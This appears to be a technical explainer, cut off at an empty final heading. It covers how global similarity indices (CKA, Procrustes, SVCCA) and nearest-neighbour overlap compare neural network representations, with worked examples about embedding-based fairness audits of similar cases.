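# Global similarity indices and nearest-neighbour agreement between neural networks

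## Two ways to compare how networks arrange the same cases

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and training tends to bring the lists of related inputs close together. Each list can be read as a position in a space of many dimensions, so a network that processes a thousand documents in effect arranges them on a map. Researchers compare two networks' maps of the same documents in two broad ways. A global index is a single number that measures how well the two maps match as a whole. A neighbour comparison checks, for each document, whether the same other documents lie closest to it on both maps. The choice of method matters to anyone who uses closeness to look things up, including auditors who test a model by finding similar cases and checking whether the model treats them alike.

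### Representations

A case here is one input, such as a described situation, a document or an image. If we feed N cases to a network and record the D numbers that one of its layers produces for each, we get a matrix with N rows and D columns, one row per case. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty ways to compare such matrices, calls this matrix a representation. A single row is often called an embedding, especially when the network was built to produce it.

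Subtracting one matrix from the other does not give a meaningful comparison of two separately trained networks, because their columns do not correspond. Ordinary training does not determine which neuron ends up with which role, so column 17 in one network has no particular relation to column 17 in another. The networks may not even have the same number of columns. Reordering the neurons would not always solve the problem, because the two maps can also differ by a rotation. Suppose one network puts a case at (3, 1) and a second network's map is the same map rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, which puts the case at (−1, 3). Both coordinates have changed, but the distance from this case to every other case is the same.

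Some differences between two maps are therefore harmless for a person who only wants to know what lies near what, and Klabunde and colleagues sort them by their effect:

- Reordering the columns, rotating the map or reflecting it leaves all distances and all angles between rows intact.
- Multiplying every number by the same positive factor stretches all distances equally and keeps the angles, so the order of near and far survives.
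- Adding the same vector to every row keeps the distances between rows but can change their angles as seen from the origin.
- Stretching one direction more than another in general preserves neither distances nor angles.

Stretching complicates the comparison because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo it. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs while their internal maps put different cases next to each other.

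### Seeds, checkpoints and versions

The smallest planned difference between two networks that an auditor might want to compare is the random seed, the number that starts the random generator used in training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs for each size. The runs at each size used the same code, training data and settings but different seeds, which changed the starting values of the parameters and how the software shuffled and packed the text into batches.

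Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model that had sudden jumps in training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed 0 run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5, which they describe as moderate. The comparison covers answers, not neighbours, and the models are small by current standards, but the result shows that average accuracy can be stable even when many individual answers differ between runs.

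A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved partway through training. Each PolyPythias run has 154 of them, spread over 143,000 training steps. Agreement between a run's final answers and its earlier ones reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed flat until roughly step 10,000, and then climbed until the end. So an audit that used a checkpoint from the middle of a run used a network whose answers to a fair number of questions would still change.

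A new version is usually a larger change, since the developer may have altered the architecture, training data and purpose all at once. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026), a paper on keeping search indexes usable after such a change, lists version upgrades, changes of model size and adaptation to new tasks as the common reasons for replacing an embedding model. Every vector may change even though the objects are the same. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, describes the spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 as "incompatible" and states that anyone who upgrades must embed all existing data again. Both models produce 3,072 numbers per input by default, so a program that subtracted an old vector from a new one would run without an error but give a meaningless result.

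The list of cases stays the same after the upgrade. Each row in the old matrix has a counterpart in the new one that comes from the same document, and this pairing is enough to compare the two maps without comparing their coordinates.

### Distance and the neighbour set

Two distances are the most common in practice. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two rows, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. Cosine distance depends only on the rows' directions, not their lengths. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the two lengths. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, so cosine distance runs from 0 to 2.

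Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which cases are near. For a case at (1, 1), Euclidean distance puts a candidate at (1, 0) nearer than one at (5, 5), at 1 against about 5.7. By cosine distance (5, 5) is nearer, because it points in the same direction as (1, 1) and its distance is therefore 0. The two distances rank candidates in the same order when all rows have length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. Many embedding services return vectors of length 1, as Google does for its default 3,072-number embeddings.

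The pool is the set of cases from which neighbours may come. A case's neighbour set is the k other cases in the pool that are closest to it, for a chosen number k. This set depends only on the order of distances within one representation, so it can be compared across networks whose coordinates are unrelated, provided that the pool, k and kind of distance are the same for each network.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. The pool contains a thousand short descriptions of disputes about money. The case of interest is a tenant who withholds rent because the heating has been broken for a month, and k is 4.

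| Neighbour | In the set under network A | In the set under network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant withholds rent over a leaking roof | yes | yes |
| Tenant withholds rent over mould in a bedroom | yes | yes |
| Tenant stops paying the service charge while the lift is out of order | yes | yes |
| Tenant pays the rent late after losing a job | yes | no |
| Customer refuses to pay a plumber who left a boiler broken | no | yes |

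Both networks' matches are reasonable. The case about late rent after a lost job shares the tenant, the landlord and the unpaid rent with the original case. The quarrel with the plumber shares the broken heating and the idea of withholding money until it is fixed.

### Overlap and Jaccard similarity

Neighbour overlap (O) is the share of the k neighbours that two networks have in common. Here they share three out of four, so O is 0.75. Jaccard similarity (J) is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. The table contains five different disputes, three of them shared, so J is 0.6. Because the two measures give different values for the same pair of lists, a reader who confuses them will misjudge how far the networks agree.

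For a single case the conversion is exact. If s neighbours are shared, O is s/k. The two sets hold 2k entries between them, of which s are duplicates, so there are 2k − s distinct neighbours and J is s/(2k − s). Dividing top and bottom by k gives

J = O/(2 − O), and in the other direction O = 2J/(1 + J).

An overlap of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The two scores are equal at 0 and 1, and Jaccard is lower everywhere in between.

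Published figures are nearly always averages over many cases, and the conversion does not hold exactly for averages. Suppose one case keeps all its neighbours and another loses all of them. Mean overlap and mean Jaccard similarity are then both 0.5, whereas the formula would convert an overlap of 0.5 to a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. A mean Jaccard similarity of J corresponds to a mean overlap between J and 2J/(1 + J), so a reported mean of 0.6 means that the networks share between 60 and 75 per cent of neighbours on average. Klabunde and colleagues note that the scores of single cases can also be inspected before averaging, which would show whether agreement is similar across cases or concentrated in some of them.

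Research on word embeddings, where the cases are words, has used this kind of overlap for some time. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, that two embedding spaces share. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, with different random starts. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. For the word "international", the first two models shared the neighbours "metropolitan", "national", "society" and "rhode", giving an overlap of 0.4 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. The first model's other six neighbours included "egyptian", "folk" and "philadelphia", while the second model's included "ballet", "chicago" and "whitney". The other two pairs of models shared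 three and five neighbours, so the average overlap across all three pairs was also 0.4.

This example covers one word in a small corpus and uses a method that modern text embeddings have replaced, so the 0.4 can't be carried over to them. It does show that the tenant example is plausible. A different random start was enough to change most of the list, and the new words look about as sensible as the old ones.

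### What a case-similarity audit does

A case-similarity audit checks whether a model treats similar cases alike. The idea comes from fairness research. Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that similar individuals should receive similar predictions. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) expresses this as a condition that the distance between two outcomes must not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two people. The condition requires a suitable measure of distance between people, which is rarely available for a given task, as Maity (2026) points out in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*. Auditors commonly use nearest neighbours instead. For text or images, the procedure has four steps.

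1. Embed the cases. The auditor runs every case in the pool through an embedding network and stores the rows.
2. Find the k nearest. For each case under audit, the auditor looks up its neighbour set.
3. Compare the verdicts. The auditor collects the audited model's verdict on the case and on each neighbour, and scores how far they agree.
4. Report the inconsistencies, as a list of pairs that the model treated differently, as a score for the whole pool, or both.

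A common score for the third step is consistency. With verdicts coded as numbers, it equals 1 minus the average gap, over all cases, between a case's verdict and the average verdict of its k neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) gives this formula but uses a reversed version, in which a smaller value means a fairer model, with five neighbours and Euclidean distance. *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models* (2024) applies the consistency score to admissions, comparing each applicant's predicted outcome with the average for the most similar profiles.

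Waller and colleagues argued in 2025 that this averaging can hide unfair treatment, a criticism the graph-models paper acknowledges. Suppose a model gives a case a score of 0.5 while two of its neighbours get 0 and two get 1. The neighbours average 0.5, so the gap is zero and the case counts as perfectly consistent, although the model gave none of its neighbours the same score. Maity describes a version that scores each pair before averaging, which would give this case 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two versions give the same result.

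An audit of this kind can also be done without looking up a fixed number of neighbours. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark built from legal cases, searched for contradictions between claims from different cases. It scored the similarity of all pairs of claims with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sampled pairs from each band of similarity, and had a language model judge whether the two claims conflicted. Which pairs counted as similar still depended on the embedding model.

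Such an audit can involve two networks. The audited model gives the verdicts, and the embedding network determines which verdicts get compared. They may be the same network, if the auditor takes the rows from the audited model's own layers, but the embedding network is often a separate product from another company. Fairness audits of tabular data may not need an embedding network, because the auditor can measure distance on columns such as age and income. A written description of a dispute has no such columns, so the auditor has to start by choosing an embedding network.

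Suppose the audited model judges that the tenant with the broken heating is justified, gives the same verdict in the roof, mould, lift and plumber cases, and judges that the tenant who lost a job is not justified. With network A, the heating case scores 0.75, and the report lists one inconsistency to investigate, the different verdicts on heating and unemployment. With network B, the heating case scores 1 and the report lists no inconsistencies, even though the model's verdicts are the same. Maity makes the same observation about audits on tabular data, where small disturbances of the features can change the neighbours, and therefore the fairness assessment, while every prediction stays fixed. Replacing the embedding network can be a larger disturbance, because it can move every row at once.

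### The question a global index raises

An auditor who has to switch from network A to network B, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn A, wants to know whether the old findings still hold. Repeating the whole audit would settle this, but it would require a new lookup for every case and a new human review of every flagged pair. A global index seems to offer an easier way to check. It is a single number, computed from all the cases together, that compares two whole representations, and on the usual scaling 1 means a perfect match. The best-known indices are centred kernel alignment (CKA), SVCCA and Procrustes similarity, which differ in what they count as a match. All of them can compare networks whose coordinates do not line up, and any of them can be computed on a sample of cases in a few lines of code.

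Suppose the auditor computes a global similarity index for networks A and B and gets 0.95. Can the auditor assume that B would have found the same neighbours as A?

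## What CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes add up

CKA, Procrustes similarity and SVCCA all add up the agreement between two networks' representations direction by direction. They weight the directions differently, so the meaning of a score of 0.95 depends on which index produced it.

Let X be network A's representation and Y be network B's, with the same N cases in the same row order. Before computing CKA, SVCCA or Procrustes, the analyst subtracts each column's mean from that column. This step, called centring, moves the mean of each representation to the origin.

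A centred map has principal directions. The first is the direction along which the cases spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along a direction is the average squared position of the cases on it. The cases' positions along a principal direction, one number per case, form a principal component. We can compare A's components with B's, even though a direction in A's space has no counterpart in B's, because each component is a list of N numbers for the same N cases. If both networks spread the disputes from housing at one end to shopping at the other, the two components will correlate strongly, whichever columns the networks used.

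### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of rows, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. This gives a table with N rows and N columns.
2. Multiply each entry in A's table by the matching entry in B's table, and add up the results.
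3. Divide by a scale factor that makes the score of any table with itself equal to 1.

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, when pairs of cases with a high dot product in one network also have a high dot product in the other. The same number comes from a shorter formula:

CKA = ‖X′Y‖²_F / (‖X′X‖_F ‖Y′Y‖_F)

Here X′Y is the table of dot products between each column of X and each column of Y. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

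Neither version shows what drives the score, so Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of A's i-th component, μⱼ the variance of B's j-th component, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Every pair of components contributes its squared correlation multiplied by both variances. A component shared by the two networks, with variance λ in each, therefore contributes λ². A shared component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much.

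Kornblith and colleagues wanted large components to count most because networks trained from different random starts develop similar large components, and because training tends to fit large components first. They also compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the 64-unit layer just before the classification, two networks agreed on a subspace of only about ten dimensions, spanned mainly by the largest components.

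"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports CKA mainly with a matching test on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from a different start. For each layer of one copy, the test looks for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, against 9.9 per cent for SVCCA. This advantage did not carry over to Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. On those, linear CKA scored between 74 and 96 per cent, depending on where in the layer the vectors came from, and SVCCA between 76 and 90 per cent. Finding the right layer is also a much coarser task than finding the right neighbours.

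CKA can use measures of similarity other than the dot product. One version uses a function that decreases with distance, and the function's width controls how much small distances count relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that this version gave results similar to the dot-product version in most of their experiments.

### Procrustes similarity

The Procrustes calculation scales the two maps to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one of them until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures how well they then match. No search is necessary, because the best rotation follows directly from X′Y. The similarity after that rotation is

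Procrustes = ‖X′Y‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F).

The numerator of Procrustes similarity is the sum of the singular values of X′Y, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes. CKA's numerator is the sum of their squares. A component that both networks share with variance λ produces a singular value proportional to λ, so it adds an amount proportional to λ to the Procrustes numerator and to λ² to CKA's.

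Papers report Procrustes results on several scales. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports both the similarity given by the formula above and its arccosine, an angle. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that the cosine of this angle equals the normalised Bures similarity. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, rescale the angle so that 1 is a perfect match. A Procrustes similarity of 0.91 becomes 0.73 on that scale, so readers need to know which scale each paper uses before comparing scores.

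### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, combined two older techniques.

1. In each network, keep the largest principal components until they account for a chosen share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, and drop the rest.
2. Find the weighted sum of A's remaining components and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly with each other. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller set runs out. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations.
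3. Average the canonical correlations.

SVCCA uses variance only in its first step, to decide which components to keep. Every component it keeps then has the same influence, even if one has a thousand times less variance than another. Raghu and colleagues dropped the low-variance components because many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise, and canonical correlation alone cannot identify which directions were important in the original map.

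### One pair of networks, three scores

Suppose networks A and B each represent the same four cases in two dimensions. They share a direction with variance 10, and each has a second direction with variance 1 that is unrelated to the other network's second direction.

| Case | Shared direction, both networks | Second direction in A | Second direction in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.16 | −1 | −1 |
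| 3 | −3.16 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −3.16 | −1 | 1 |

For CKA, the dot products of case 1 with cases 1 to 4 are 11, 9, −9 and −11 in A, and 11, 9, −11 and −9 in B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 121 + 81 + 99 + 99 = 400. Doing the same with A's row and itself gives 404. The other three rows have the same totals, so CKA is 400/404, or 0.99. The formula with variances gives the same value, 10²/(10² + 1²) = 100/101.

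Procrustes similarity is 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91. The shared direction holds 91 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA with a 90 per cent variance threshold keeps only that direction and gives 1. With a 99 per cent threshold, it keeps both directions. The correlations are then 1 and 0, and SVCCA gives their mean, 0.5.

The example generalises to any pair of networks whose components have the same variances and either match exactly or are unrelated. CKA is then the matching components' share of the squared variances, Procrustes similarity is their share of the variance, and SVCCA is their share of the number of components kept. The indices can differ much more than in the four-case example. Suppose the shared direction has variance 100 and each network has a hundred unrelated directions of variance 1, so that half of the variance is unrelated.

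| Index | One unrelated direction | A hundred unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 90% cut | 1 | 0.01 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Cloos and colleagues checked the rule on recordings from monkeys' brains in five experiments. They replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance and compared the altered data with the original. CKA fell in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and the Procrustes cosine fell in proportion to the variance, as the formulas predict.

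They also ran the comparison in the opposite direction, starting from noise and adjusting it step by step to raise its score against a reference dataset. When they maximised CKA, the noise reached a high score while many of the smaller components were still missing. Those components appeared much earlier when they maximised the angular Procrustes score. On the one dataset where they mapped which combinations of scores were possible, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

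Language models can have variance as lopsided as in these examples. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2, one or two components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, because a few units take extremely large values. If a single component held 90 per cent of the variance in both networks and matched exactly, CKA would be at least 0.98 even if the remaining components were unrelated. In other models it studied, such as Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of components to reach those shares.

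*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neighbouring layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found that the average correlation of the top three components rose and fell with CKA, with sharp drops at layers 4 and 12. The pattern disappeared when the average included the top ten components. Some researchers now correct for the influence of the dominant components. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing the index.

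### Changes that leave the scores the same

The first section sorted the differences between two maps by their effect on distances. The three indices respond to those differences as follows.

| Change to one map | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering columns, rotation or reflection | same | same | same |
| Multiplying every number by one positive factor | same | same | same |
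| Adding one vector to every row | same | same | same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | changes | changes | same, if the cut keeps the same subspace |

The third row depends on centring and on when it is done. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* scales every vector to length 1 before centring, so its scores can change if someone shifts the original vectors and scales them again.

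For CKA and Procrustes similarity, a score of exactly 1 means that the two maps differ only by changes in the first three rows. All Euclidean distances are then the same up to a common factor, so every case has the same Euclidean neighbours in both networks. An SVCCA score of 1 does not guarantee this, because one network may have stretched a direction that the other compressed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that indices based on canonical correlation give a perfect score to two representations with the same components, however much the sizes of those components differ between the two.

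Raghu and colleagues, who invented SVCCA, wanted an index that stretching could not affect, so that they could compare layers and networks with no natural alignment. As the first section noted, a later layer can undo a stretch. Kornblith and colleagues, who favoured CKA, replied that an index should respond to stretching because training depends on the scale of each direction, this scale is consistent across networks, and distances between cases are useful for other tasks. Their reply is more relevant to an auditor, because looking up neighbours uses the distances as they are, with no later layer to undo a stretch.

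Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of index matters less for networks trained on hard tasks. They prove that if a linear map connects two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, the units of that layer match one to one. But in networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, matched units may still differ by a scale factor that can vary from unit to unit. This is unequal stretching, so the theorem does not guarantee equal distances.

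### Why canonical correlations reach 1 when cases are few

With too few cases, canonical correlations of 1 appear even between networks that have nothing in common. Each column of X is a list of N numbers, so the weighted sums of A's columns form a subspace of N-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of B's columns form another. Centring makes every list sum to zero, so both subspaces must fit within the same N − 1 dimensions.

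The four-case example shows the problem on a small scale. Centring leaves a three-dimensional space, and each network's two columns span a plane in it. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share at least a line. Any list of numbers on that line is a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's, so it gives a correlation of 1. So one of the two canonical correlations in the example would have been 1 whatever the networks had learned.

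*High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) explains that two subspaces of dimensions p and q inside a space of dimension S overlap in at least p + q − S dimensions. Each dimension of overlap produces one correlation of exactly 1. For two networks with 768 columns each and a thousand cases, at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 of the 768 correlations equal 1, so the mean correlation is at least about 0.70 however different the networks are. With 3,072 columns, the default for the Gemini embeddings, and the same thousand cases, every correlation would normally be 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved more broadly that no index unaffected by invertible linear transformations can tell full-rank representations apart once they have at least as many columns as there are cases.

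Having slightly more cases than the limit does not solve the problem. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) warns that canonical correlations are generally much too high unless the number of cases is well above the number of dimensions. SVCCA's first step helps by reducing the number of dimensions, and it helps more when it keeps fewer components. CKA does not force matches in this way, but it can also be inflated when there are many dimensions and few cases.

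### How much of a representation can go missing

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested the weighting in practice. They fed sentences from a standard collection to BERT base, a 2018 language model with 768 units per layer. They then removed principal components from one layer's representation, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. For each index, they recorded how many components they had to remove before the dissimilarity exceeded the seed baseline, which is the average dissimilarity between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

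They tested CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA. PWCCA is a relative of SVCCA that keeps every component but gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of the original representation. To see whether the missing components mattered, they also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. With the full last layer, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

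| Index | Share of last-layer components removed before the score exceeded the seed baseline | Components left, out of 768 | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

So by CKA, a copy of BERT missing more than nine-tenths of its components was still closer to the original than a retrained copy was. This is because, when only the smallest components are removed, CKA between the full and reduced representations is the square root of the share of squared variance that remains. Procrustes similarity is the square root of the share of unsquared variance that remains. Removing all hundred weak directions in the earlier example would leave CKA at 0.995 and Procrustes similarity at 0.71.

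These thresholds depend on the seed baseline as well as on the response to deletion, and PWCCA did badly on a separate test of seeds. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT copies as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did best on that comparison, and Procrustes also did better than PWCCA. Ding and colleagues then correlated each index with differences in classifier accuracy. CKA had the highest correlation when the representations varied by layer and seed (0.91 for film reviews, against 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA), but the lowest when they varied by seed and deleted components (0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA). Procrustes was close to the highest in both cases.

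Ding and colleagues measured damage with a linear classifier, which suits these indices. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA and indices based on canonical correlation measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. That average can stay high even when performance on one task drops, as it did on the film reviews. Ding and colleagues did not check whether cases kept their neighbours when components were removed.

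*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test with ResNet-18, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA passed the seed baseline only after 99 per cent of the components were deleted, compared with about 90 per cent for the index the paper proposes. *Geometric Stability* (2026) instead removed the largest components first, using artificial data whose components shrink steadily in size. Removing the largest component lowered the representation's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.27, and removing the five largest lowered it to 0.04.

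## What decides which cases are nearest

A neighbour set depends only on the order of the distances from one case, so it uses much less information than a global index. Two networks can therefore give a case the same neighbours even when their distances differ widely, and small differences in distance can change which cases are nearest.

### Only the order counts

Suppose network A gives these cosine distances from the tenant with the broken heating to the five nearest disputes.

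| Dispute | Distance in A |
|---|---|
| Leaking roof | 0.310 |
| Lost job | 0.318 |
| Mould | 0.321 |
| Lift | 0.323 |
| Plumber | 0.326 |

With k = 3, the tenant's neighbours are the roof, lost job and mould cases. They would stay the same if another network doubled every distance, squared it or added 0.2 to it, because the order of the distances would not change. Any strictly increasing function preserves the neighbours, and the function can differ from case to case. For example, a network could stretch the distances around the tenant and compress those around a dissatisfied shopper without changing the neighbours of either.

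*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared image networks with text networks. After a correction for chance, the networks still agreed significantly on which cases were neighbours, but not on local distances.

At the boundary of the set, however, a tiny change in distance can replace one case with another. If mould moves from 0.321 to 0.3222 and the lift moves from 0.323 to 0.3218, the lift replaces mould. Each distance changes by less than half a per cent, but the overlap between the old and new sets is 0.67 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.5.

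### The neighbour margin

The neighbour margin is the gap between the distance to the k-th neighbour and the distance to the next nearest case. For k = 3 it is 0.323 − 0.321 = 0.002. If every distance from the tenant's case changes by less than 0.001, all three neighbours stay below 0.322, the midpoint of the gap, and every other case stays above it, so the set cannot change. In general, a case keeps its neighbours if every distance from it changes by less than half the margin.

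This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, all the distances could rise by 0.1 without changing the order. A swap happens only when an outsider's distance falls relative to a member's by at least the gap between them, which is never smaller than the margin. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives the equivalent condition for the top two results of a search, which can trade places once their scores change by amounts that differ by more than the gap. If two networks use different scales, an analyst can rescale B's distances to match A's as closely as possible before applying the condition, since rescaling does not affect the order.

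If two points each move by less than some amount, the Euclidean distance between them changes by less than twice that amount. So the neighbour set stays the same if every case moves by less than a quarter of the margin after the best rotation. With a margin of 0.002, that limit is 0.0005.

### Crowding and near-duplicates

Margins are small where many cases compete for the last place. Suppose the pool lies evenly around a case in D dimensions. The number of cases within distance r then grows in proportion to r^D, just as area grows with r² and volume with r³. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r, the gap to the next case is roughly

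margin ≈ r/(kD).

With r = 0.32 and k = 3, this gives a margin of about 0.05 in two dimensions and 0.002 in fifty. In a dense region the k-th neighbour is closer, so both r and the margin are smaller. Real pools are not evenly spread, so D should be the number of directions in which nearby cases vary, which may be much smaller than the number of columns.

Near-duplicates can make the margin even smaller. If the pool contains two write-ups of the same dispute, their Euclidean distances from any third case differ by at most the distance between them. So if one write-up is the last case included in the set and the other is the first left out, the margin is at most the distance between the two write-ups.

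With exact copies, the margin can be zero, and the neighbour set is then not well defined. Klabunde and colleagues require every member to be strictly more similar to the case than every non-member, which no set satisfies if there is a tie at the boundary. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) defines the set as the k cases with the smallest total distance, and more than one set meets that definition if there is such a tie. Software has to break the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as the order in which the cases are stored.

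### High dimension and distance concentration

As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike relative to their size, an effect called distance concentration. Lopez Fune derives it for vectors with independent coordinates. The squared distance between two such vectors is the sum of D random contributions, one from each coordinate. The typical distance grows in proportion to √D while its spread stays roughly constant, so the relative spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. For vectors with 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, the typical distance is about 78 and the standard deviation is about 1.

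Lopez Fune also ran simulations with 500 points drawn from seven distributions, in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the gap between the best cosine scores shrank, and the Jaccard similarity between neighbour sets before and after a small disturbance fell sharply. But independent random points have no meaningful neighbours, so these simulations are close to a worst case.

Searches over real embeddings evidently work, and *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. It starts from two older theorems about relative variance, the variance of the distances divided by their squared mean. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if relative variance goes to zero as dimensions are added, the farthest case ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009 that if it does not go to zero, a large enough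 pool prevents this.

Relative variance can stay high when a few directions hold most of the variance. For principal components that vary independently and have distributions of the same shape, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² replaces D in the calculation, where λᵢ is the variance of the i-th component. The earlier example with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1 has 101 dimensions, but its distances concentrate about as much as they would in four.

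That makes it easy to tell near cases from far ones, which is a weaker property than a wide neighbour margin. Lakshman and colleagues prove that a search can be made stable in Beyer's sense by adding a large enough penalty to the distance of every case that fails a filter. For example, an auditor could penalise every dispute unrelated to housing. The plumber case would then be much farther away than the mould and lift cases, but the gap between those two would still be 0.002.

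### Hubs

High dimension also produces hubs, which are cases that appear in many neighbour sets. If every case has k neighbours, a case appears in k sets on average. Lopez Fune used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all points appear equally often, to measure how unequally the simulated points appeared in neighbour sets, and found that inequality rose with dimension.

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the map. The squared Euclidean distance between a case x and a candidate neighbour y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. In centred, high-dimensional data, the dot product x·y is usually small compared with the squared lengths, so a candidate with a small length is relatively close to almost every case. It can therefore enter x's neighbour set without particularly resembling x.

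Many neighbour sets can depend on the position of a single hub. Suppose a hub belongs to 200 of the 1,000 neighbour sets in the dispute pool, with k = 4. If the hub lies farther from the centre in network B and all 200 sets lose it, that alone lowers the average overlap by 0.05.

### What changing k does

The choice of k determines which gap is the margin. Suppose network B gives the distances below, and every dispute not in the table is at a distance of 0.350 or more in both networks.

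| Dispute | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking roof | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Lost job | 0.318 | 0.327 |
| Mould | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| Lift | 0.323 | 0.319 |
| Plumber | 0.326 | 0.317 |

No distance in the table differs by more than 0.009, but the agreement between A and B depends heavily on k.

| k | Margin in A | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
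| 3 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | at least 0.024 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 5, the margin is wide enough that the same five disputes remain nearest. Distances would have to change much more for a sixth dispute to replace one of them. At k = 1, two distances have changed by more than 0.004, so the margin condition fails, but the leaking roof is still the nearest case.

Averages over many cases usually depend less on k, because two effects roughly cancel. As k grows, swapping one neighbour changes the overlap less, since each swap lowers it by 1/k. But by the formula for evenly spread cases, the gaps near the boundary also shrink in proportion to 1/k, so the same movement in distances can swap more neighbours.

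This may explain a result from Wendlandt and colleagues. They trained GloVe, which also gives each word one fixed vector, ten times on the same text. For words of similar frequency, the overlap was about the same with ten neighbours as with larger numbers, such as 100. The comparison somewhat favours larger numbers, because the overlap expected by chance rises with the number of neighbours.

### What each score ignores

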